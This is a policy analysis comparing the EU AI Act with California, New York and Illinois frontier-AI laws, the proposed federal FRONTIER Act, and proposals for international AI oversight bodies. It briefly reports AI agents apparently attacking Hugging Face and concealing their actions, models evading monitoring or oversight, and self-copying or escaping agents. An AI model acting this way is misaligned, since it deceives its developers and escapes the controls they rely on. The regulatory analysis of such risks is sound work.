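The Commission's first reaction to the June cut-off was mild. Von der Leyen met the other G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies on 17 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off. According to the Croatian news site tportal, she praised American steps to make companies release powerful models responsibly and compared testing AI to testing aircraft before take-off. She also said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely. But the Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Some European lawmakers were blunter, calling Washington's power a "kill switch" and demanding AI sovereignty, the ability to manage without foreign suppliers.

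EU leaders later held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal summit in Dublin, joined by Mistral's chief, Arthur Mensch, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Von der Leyen said "tech sovereignty" would require at least €500 billion in investment and promised a financing proposal, The Brussels Times reported. Europe is mobilising about €30 billion, roughly 6% of that sum, for seven "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium.

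Gigafactories would help European developers train larger models, but if the facilities run on American chips, Europe will still depend partly on the United States. A European model trained on American chips would stay available after a directive like the one in June, because Commerce couldn't cut off a European company's customers in the same way. Its successor might still need chips that Washington could withhold, and BIS has already used "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

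Open-weight models are a cheaper safeguard against losing access, because a hospital that has downloaded a model's parameters can keep running it whatever Commerce decides. Such models have so far avoided export restrictions, since nobody can practically contain them once they are public (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). They trail the best closed models by several months, so a hospital would give up some capability in exchange for secure access.

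### Who needs whom

The EU has leverage over American developers because they need European customers. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and earns a fifth of it in Europe. Leaving would cost it €8 billion a year in revenue, while the largest fine for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models would be €1.2 billion. It would almost certainly stay, even if it thought the rules were bad.

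That leverage is much weaker against an export control. A company that ignored the June letter would have risked criminal penalties, so Anthropic could help its European customers only by arguing with its own government. The administration also had commercial reasons to settle. Rozenshtein points out that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, and Axios reported that Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped calm the dispute. The Pentagon's chief information officer took the other side, writing that some things were "simply more important than revenue cycles".

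So revenue probably helped to shorten the cut-off, but it didn't prevent it. It's hard to say how much European revenue mattered, because American customers had lost the models too. Next time, Americans may keep their access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. Dean Ball, a former White House official, expects that people will have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. Once developers can check nationality reliably, Washington could cut off Europeans but not Americans, and there would be far less pressure at home to end the ban. Mythos 5 already returned to American organisations first, in June, and to ENISA only by September.

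## How do American frontier AI laws compare with the Act?

The Commerce Department used export rules against Anthropic in June. It had no more specific law to use, because Congress has never passed one on frontier models. Three states have passed their own: California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. A bill in the House of Representatives would replace most of the state requirements with federal rules that are stricter than the Act in some ways and much looser in others.

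### Three states, one template

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's figure. A company that trains one must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they decide that a model is dangerous, what they do about it, when they bring in outsiders and how they protect the model's parameters. About every three months, these larger companies must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks of using their models internally.

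SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding on it. If a developer publishes a promise not to release any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and then releases one, California's attorney general can sue. But if the developer promises only to "consider additional safeguards", it can comply by considering them without adopting any. The law lists the subjects that a framework must address and leaves the substance to the developer. Under the Act, by contrast, the AI Office can tell a provider that its measures aren't good enough.

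SB 53 also covers a narrower range of harms than the Act. It deals with "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The Act counts harm to fundamental rights and to society, so a model that discriminated against millions of people could pose a systemic risk under it, but SB 53 would not cover that discrimination.

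Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed California's example. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. New York's law requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and has a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations.

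Illinois's SB 315 passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. He complained that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported. The law borrows heavily from the other two (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)), but it also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of them does (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)).

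The audits required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* start in 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company must give the auditor unredacted documents, and it can't make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of getting the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and the law's other requirements, and how good its internal controls are. The audit clause doesn't require the auditor to test the model or to judge whether the framework itself is adequate.

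California passed two laws on auditing in 2026. SB 813 covers independent organisations that verify developers' safety work, and AB 1405 covers AI auditors. Both matter beyond California because Illinois will need competent auditors by 2028, and there may not be many.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models nationwide. People use the same reasoning about the Brussels effect. It works best for duties that a company performs once, such as publishing a framework, which Larkfield can't do in Illinois only.

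### The federal bill

Two federal proposals appeared in the summer of 2026. The first, a draft called the Great American AI Act, would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned in June that its preemption language could displace the three state laws. The second was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. The House sent it to two committees that day (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)).

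The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts companies differently. Any company that has trained a model that meets that threshold must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer must also publish a framework and hire an annual auditor. A developer is large if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization".

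Because the bill counts spending, it would reach some companies that the states exempt from writing a framework. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in development costs, for example, is "large" under the bill but exempt under the state laws. Conversely, if the bill displaced state law, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $400 million on AI would lose its state duty to write a framework without gaining a federal one.

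A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the bill's verifiers, who would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, each verifier would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. Unlike an Illinois auditor, a verifier would have to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. This avoids the staffing problem that the AI Office has in Brussels, but moves it to private firms that the developers hire. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, so the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence.

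Unlike Article 55 of the Act, the bill also defines how much risk is acceptable. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. For example, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping to cause an outbreak that kills 50,000 people would cause 50 expected deaths a year. If it also sped up medical research enough to save 500 people a year, a verifier could find it acceptable. Many people would not accept a chemical plant that posed the same risk, however useful its products.

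### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's release, internal use or even development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order against Larkfield's model Tern on 1 June 2028, without warning because there seems to be no time, and Larkfield receives it that day. The order takes effect on receipt. Larkfield has until 11 June to ask for a hearing, and if it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 11 July. The provisional order lapses on 16 July unless the Secretary has issued a final one by then, with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Larkfield can't challenge the provisional order in court until there is a final one, unless it claims that the power itself is unconstitutional.

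An emergency order is faster than anything the Commission can do under the Act, and it covers a model that nobody outside the company has used. It would also have been fairer to Anthropic than the June letter, because it must describe the danger and state what would end the restrictions. Section 8 would become the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

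It wouldn't protect Europeans from another cut-off. An order can apply to particular "categories of persons", which could mean foreigners. Commerce could also rely on a different ground, such as keeping technology away from foreign militaries, and argue that section 8 didn't apply.

### The White House Accord

For now, the federal government has only a voluntary agreement with AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it morally binding.

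Even so, the Accord gets its signatories to accept outside auditors, which the Act doesn't require and Illinois won't require until 2028. The FTC might also sue a company for deception if it publicly claimed to have an auditor and didn't. That enforcement would be weak and indirect, and it would depend on an agency whose leaders the president appoints.

### Side by side

The table compares the Act's rules for models with systemic risk with the three state laws and the federal bill.

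| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models, presumed above 10^25 operations; smaller models by designation | Developers of models above 10^26; main duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California | Developers of models above 10^26; more duties with higher revenue and AI spending |
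| Published framework | Under the Code, a full version for the AI Office and a public summary where needed | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, meeting federal minimum requirements |
| Outside audit | No annual audit; the Code provides for outside evaluators | None in SB 53 itself | No annual audit | Annual, from 2028 | Annual; licensed verifiers as well for the largest |
| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
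| Power to stop a release | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | None | None | None on safety grounds | Commerce Secretary can suspend release, internal use or development |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
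| Start date | Duties August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028 | None; main duties one year after enactment |

Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the source for the Illinois penalties and notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

### A model between the thresholds

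Suppose Larkfield trains a smaller model, Wren, with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it in Germany and California. Wren's training compute is five times the Act's threshold, so the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk. Larkfield has the same duties for Wren as for Tern, unless it persuades the Commission that Wren is an exception.

Wren is at half the US threshold, so neither the state laws nor the federal bill would treat it as a frontier model. Larkfield doesn't have to include Wren in its framework, write a transparency report about it or report incidents it causes. SB 53 "encourages" developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't penalize those that don't.

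However, the American definitions also count the computing that a developer spends on modifying a model after the original training run. If Larkfield spends another 6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, Wren's total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and it becomes a frontier model in all three states. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes. Larkfield is a frontier developer because it trained Tern, so a member of its safety staff who warns the attorney general that Wren is dangerous has legal protection, even when Larkfield has no safety duties for Wren itself.

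The gap between the thresholds is likely to matter less for the leading developers, whose newest models may all exceed 10^26, than for companies a step behind them and for smaller models made by distillation. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below its threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and has no procedure for designating a single smaller model. That is worrying if small models will soon be as dangerous as today's largest. An emergency order does extend to later models trained in substantial part on the outputs of the model it names, but the government must act against the original first.

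### A fine for a company with $30 billion in turnover

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of $30 billion breaks one of its duties.

- Under the Act, the maximum is 3% of turnover, or $900 million.
- Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million for one violation. The company takes that much in about 18 minutes.
- In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat.
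- Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum is $1 million for each day that a violation continues. A month's delay in publishing a framework could cost $30 million, and a single violation would need 900 days to reach the EU maximum.

Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day. Over the 90 days of a final order, that comes to $900 million, the same as the EU's maximum. People who willfully defied the order could also go to prison for up to ten years. The Act has no comparable penalty for model providers.

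These are maximum penalties, and violations can add up. If the company failed to publish reports on five models and missed three incident deadlines, California could seek $8 million, which would still be a small sum for it. The state laws work mainly by making companies publish information that journalists, customers and anyone who later sues can hold them to.

### What American law asks that the Act doesn't

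American law is clearest on models used only inside the company, where the Act is most disputed. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", and Illinois copied the clause. The requirement applies even to a model the developer never sells.

The state laws are much weaker than the Act on incidents. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured, and other harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it reaches 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had to report it only under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, depending on what the agents concealed. The FRONTIER Act treats any loss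 of control as reportable, even if nobody is injured. Had it been in force, OpenAI would have had to report the attack by 23 July at the latest, three days after it concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

The Act's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm, so on this point the federal bill is the strictest of the five. But the Act is more demanding in most other respects. It applies to models a tenth the size and covers a much wider range of harms. Providers must document their models for the companies that build on them and publish a summary of their training data. The Act also lets the regulator test models directly. SB 53 gives no state official that power and is enforced only through civil penalties, which the attorney general has to win in court.

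### Does either side accept the other's rules?

Compliance with the Act doesn't count as compliance with any of the American texts, or vice versa.

California and Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of some or all of their own. California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal standards for reporting incidents, and a company that meets them satisfies the state's reporting duty. In Illinois, a designated federal regime can replace the whole state law if it also requires equivalent audits. In both states, a company that chooses this route and then breaks the federal standard also breaks state law. Neither clause mentions foreign rules, and the FRONTIER Act has no such clause. New York's law follows the same template, so it is unlikely to accept compliance with European rules.

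Unlike SB 315, a separate Illinois bill would have given the EU's Code legal effect in an American state, as a defense against lawsuits. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have protected developers from liability for mass deaths or billion-dollar damage if they had published safety protocols and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol could have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU Act, which in practice means the Code, or by letting a federal agency test its models.

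European rules can still influence American ones indirectly. SB 53 and SB 315 require companies to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate "international standards", and the federal bill mentions widely accepted international approaches. California's Department of Technology must also consider the thresholds in international standards when it reviews its definitions each year, but it has to align them with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes. A company can submit its California framework as evidence that its methods are adequate to the AI Office, which would decide how much weight to give it.

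### Would a federal law become the main framework?

The leading developers are American, and so are most of their staff and servers. On one view, a federal law would therefore become the main framework for frontier models almost automatically, and the Act would be a set of extra requirements for one export market. Obernolte argues that his bill would give developers a "single, clear national standard to build on" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

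California gives good reason to doubt that a law will overtake the Act just because it comes from the place where the developers are based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there, and SB 53 took effect seven months before the Commission could enforce anything. But California can't test a model or stop its release, and its largest fine for one violation is trivial for these companies. Whether a home-country law overtakes the Act depends on the powers it gives the regulator.

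The FRONTIER Act does contain such powers. Verifiers would work inside the largest developers all year, the government would get regular reports on internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a training run. By the time a model reached the AI Office, American officials and verifiers might have argued with the company about it for a year. If the bill passed in its present form and Commerce staffed the new office properly, safety teams at the few largest developers would probably think about the American regime more than any other. The EU Act would be secondary in those companies' daily work, and perhaps in substance too, if the verifiers' test methods became standard.

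The Act would remain the only binding regime for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and for harms short of catastrophe. Congress can displace state laws such as those of Illinois, but it cannot displace EU law, so an American company selling in Europe would still have to satisfy both the bill and the Act. The bill would also apply to European companies, because it covers any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". If Mistral trained a model above the bill's threshold and sold it in the US, it would have to report to both US and EU authorities.

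The bill's effect on state law is more immediate. Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. California could argue that obligations already in force aren't "new", but the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, and the sponsors plainly intend it to cover SB 53. States could still protect children, regulate companies that merely use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The whistleblower rules would probably survive, since they concern employees' disclosures rather than developers' conduct.

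Section 9 has no start date, while the federal framework and audits are not due until a year after enactment. Read literally, the bill would remove the state duties at once and leave developers with no legal obligation to have a framework for up to twelve months. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary's regulations would be due by 28 August and the first frameworks on 1 March 2028. If the first verifier got its licence in December 2027, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire one. During much of that time, the Act would be the only comprehensive law on frontier models in force on either side of the Atlantic.

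H.R. 9925 will probably never pass. It expires when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats are due to take control of Congress that month. A November 2026 proposal for "floor preemption" would displace state laws weaker than the federal one but keep stricter ones. Illinois could then, for example, lower its threshold to 10^25 operations to match the EU's.

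Floor preemption would please the states, but it would weaken the single national standard that Obernolte wants. That standard is presumably much of what developers would get in return for accepting audits and emergency orders. Any bill would also need the signature of a president who has so far preferred voluntary agreements, or enough votes to override his veto. The unanimous vote in the Illinois House shows that the basic template can attract both parties, but preemption is harder to agree on, and Congress seems unlikely to settle it quickly.

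## Would an international body displace the Act or depend on it?

While Congress argued over preemption in the autumn of 2026, other governments looked for ways to deal with frontier models together. By December, governments had proposed an international board, signed two joint statements and started talks between Washington and Beijing. None of these steps gave anyone legal power over a developer. The proposals still matter for the Act, because a body that could only make recommendations would need laws like the Act to make them binding, whereas a body with inspectors could take over some of the AI Office's work.

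### A board modelled on bank regulation

In September Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested an AI safety board similar to the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed this "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, Solomon said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they do what they are supposed to.

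Global News (2026) reported that Solomon told reporters in Ottawa on 3 December that the need had become more urgent. Days earlier the government had disclosed an apparent attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. When reporters asked whether the board was definitely going ahead, he said only that Canada was working with its allies.

Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from 2011 to 2018, so he knows how little it can do by itself. The G20 countries set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators, as well as the European Commission and the European Central Bank. The FSB can't order a bank to do anything, and its charter creates no legal obligations even for its members.

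Its rule on how much money the biggest banks must have available to cover losses is a good example. During the crisis, governments rescued failing banks with public money because the banks' own investors couldn't absorb the losses. In November 2015, when Carney was chair, the FSB published a standard called total loss-absorbing capacity. Under it, the world's most important banks should have capital and certain kinds of debt worth at least 16% of their risk-weighted assets (their loans and investments, with the riskier ones counted more heavily) from 1 January 2019, and at least 18% from 2022. A bank with €500 billion in risk-weighted assets would therefore need at least €80 billion at first and €90 billion later.

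The FSB couldn't make any bank comply. The Commission proposed a matching EU rule in November 2016, and the European Parliament and the national governments adopted it in May 2019. It has applied since 27 June 2019 as Article 92a of the Capital Requirements Regulation, nearly six months after the FSB's starting date. The EU used the same percentages as the FSB, but under the EU rule European authorities could restrict the dividends of a bank that fell short, and the bank could challenge the restriction in the EU's courts.

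The EU doesn't always copy international standards faithfully. In December 2014 the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes most international standards on bank capital, rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" with its own, but European banks went on following EU law.

An AI board that worked like this would depend on the Act. Suppose that in 2028 the board recommends that developers test whether a model can copy itself to other computers without help. The AI Office could have the Code of Practice revised to include the test, and a company that hadn't signed the Code would have to show that its own methods were just as good. In a country without a frontier law, developers could ignore the recommendation. The Act's content would then come from the board, at least for that test, but the board would depend more on the Commission than the reverse, because it would need the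 Commission to get developers to follow its recommendation.

An international body would depend on the Act even more if the United States stayed out. The Financial Stability Board works partly because its members include the countries where the largest banks are headquartered. An AI board without the United States could reach OpenAI and Anthropic only through the laws of the places where they sell, and the Act is the obvious choice.

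Solomon's version would go beyond the FSB, which leaves the examination of individual banks to their supervisors. To evaluate models before release, the board would need engineers, secure test environments and access to the models. If access depended on the developers' consent, the board could lose it, as UK AISI lost its early access for a while when the White House objected. The AI Office could still share the cost of building tests with other governments.

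Ottawa hasn't promised money on that scale. On 3 December, Solomon announced $2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute's cybersecurity research. When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

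### An inspectorate under a treaty

The statement that European leaders signed at the UN leaves room for a much stronger body. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September, and Stubb's office published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. The 22 include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as von der Leyen, who represents the Commission. By the next day, 21 countries had signed.

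The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement isn't binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. It creates no agency, and the thresholds are still to be negotiated. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

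The Commission's president signed the statement, but the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India didn't. Neither did France, Italy or Poland, three of the EU's five most populous countries.

Stubb told POLITICO that he would personally prefer a new institution under the UN, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though he left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN. The IAEA checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreements based on it require most countries to accept the agency's inspectors, who measure uranium and plutonium, seal containers, install cameras and compare their findings with the country's own records.

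An AI inspectorate might check how much computing power a company has used and test its models during development. It would then be doing the AI Office's job of evaluating models under Article 92, but earlier and inside a laboratory in California. A treaty that the EU joins ranks above an EU regulation, so if the treaty let the inspectors make the final decision on whether a model had passed its tests, the Commission would have to accept that decision, even if the Act said otherwise. This is the only proposed design that could make the Act legally subordinate.

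European nuclear inspection suggests that an international body and the EU's own regulator would probably work side by side. Euratom, the European nuclear community, already had its own inspectors when the IAEA began to inspect civil nuclear material in Euratom's member states, under an agreement that took effect in 1977. Both still inspect it. The IAEA uses Euratom's work but draws its own conclusions, and the Commission keeps its own powers over companies. In 1990 it put a German nuclear fuel company under outside administration for four months for breaking Euratom's rules.

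The IAEA can't fine companies or take their products off the market. It can report a country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. If an AI inspectorate relied on the Council in the same way, it couldn't get an American company punished without US agreement. Someone would still need the power to fine the company or take its model off the market, and in the EU that would be the European Commission.

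The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at the sites they choose to offer. If Washington and Beijing got the same terms for AI, inspectors would be shut out of most of the laboratories training the most capable models. They could still visit laboratories in Finland and Norway, but nobody there is training a model as strong as Mythos.

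Trump has ruled out American participation for now. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Karadeglija. A later president might disagree, but the Senate would have to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, and even with full American support it did not open until 1957.

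Treaties about AI aren't progressing any faster. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU and 18 countries have signed it, but none had ratified it by March 2026, according to Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*. They studied 13 AI documents issued since 2018 by the EU, the UN, the OECD and similar bodies, and classed only the Act as a regulatory instrument. The rest were mostly guidelines and recommendations.

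AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights organisation, thinks the UN effort is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that governments have lost control of the companies, not of the technology, and that the EU and the US could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against computer attacks. He's right about the timing, but governments can negotiate and enforce at the same time. The Commission sent its requests for information while von der Leyen was signing statements. The prospect of a treaty would be harmful if it became an excuse to postpone a difficult case against an American company.

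The Act would also shape the negotiations. Under EU law, member states can't on their own conclude a treaty that would affect common EU rules, so France or Finland couldn't join a treaty on testing general-purpose models and leave the Commission to adapt the Act afterwards. The EU would have to be a party, and the Commission would normally negotiate for it. National security remains with the member states, so a government that wanted to exclude the EU would probably present the treaty as a security matter.

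### The promises made in Paris

Statements without legal force don't raise that problem, and three EU governments signed one without the Commission on 9 November. The statement, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron held with about 50 participants, many of them by video. Global News counted Japan among the first governments to endorse the call, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists attendees separately from signatories. The leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but their governments aren't on the list of signatories.

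That list, which the Canadian prime minister's office published and Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces, has three parts:

- the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- executives of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
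- four other organisations, LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri.

China's government is missing, as are Google and Meta, BetaKit points out. The call remains open to new signatories.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. That may be why she is not on the list. Britain's absence is harder to understand. It refused to sign the declaration of an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, partly because it thought the text did too little about national security, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, but the new call deals with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Perhaps the prime minister, Andy Burnham, is waiting to sign the agreement he wants to broker during Britain's G20 presidency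 in 2027.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes the commitments. Developers promise to publish the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Together they plan a common framework for evaluation and a public collection of non-sensitive test results.

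The French presidency says this is the first declaration to gather commitments from AI companies in support of a coordinated international response. That somewhat overstates its novelty, since 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. The Seoul promise is still an encouraging precedent for Paris, because such frameworks are now part of the EU's Code and a legal duty in California, which suggests that a voluntary pledge can prepare the ground for a law.

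Much of the Paris call repeats measures Europe already has. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had already signed the Code, which provides for outside evaluators, and the AI Office has a tool for whistleblowers. Google signed the Code but not the Paris call, and Meta signed neither, yet both must comply with the Act.

Some of the promises go further than the Act. The signatories want to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, including a possible loss of control over a model. A company that caught an escaping agent before it did harm might have no duty under the Act to tell the Commission, but still have promised in Paris to tell somebody. The public collection would let a hospital in Turin read test results that would otherwise go only to the AI Office. Governments also promised to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage across borders.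 The Act leaves that question open, and the Commission withdrew its own proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025.

Nobody can enforce the Paris Call. The French communiqué includes neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, one of the non-profits that later asked EU leaders to support Canada's board, said the call lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. If OpenAI broke its Paris promise on independent evaluation, the Canadian government could complain, but the Commission could at least ask whether the same failure breached Article 55 of the Act.

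The signatories plan to build their common framework partly on the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US, Britain, Japan, Canada, the EU and others founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not a founding member. Member institutes have run exercises in which several of them test the same model and compare results. These exercises are necessary because a common limit on risk is useless if two laboratories measure the same model and get different answers.

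The network has no inspectors and no authority over its members. Its methods can come to apply to companies in Europe through the Code, but like the FSB's percentages, they create duties only after a European authority has accepted them.

### What Brussels wants

Von der Leyen promoted independent testing of models before release at the G7 summit in Évian in June, and three months later she signed the UN statement, which supported the same idea. The Act doesn't require independent testing, since providers may use their own staff. The Commission is therefore seeking more internationally than the Act requires, and an international agreement might oblige the EU to tighten the Act.

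The Évian summit took place days after Washington cut off the Anthropic models, and SecurityWeek reported that the dispute had fuelled European distrust of American dominance in technology. At the summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition, and Carney reportedly agreed that the Americans could lead one. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting in Ottawa that week where people from government-linked AI policy organisations argued instead for a group of middle powers, apart from the US and China, that could have authority over AI companies. One adviser added that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, nothing would happen, because Canada doesn't have the chips to back it up.

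The EU is short of chips too, but unlike Canada it has a law with large fines and a market that developers don't want to lose. That makes the Act useful in negotiations. If the EU joined a coalition, American companies would already be regulated by one of its members.

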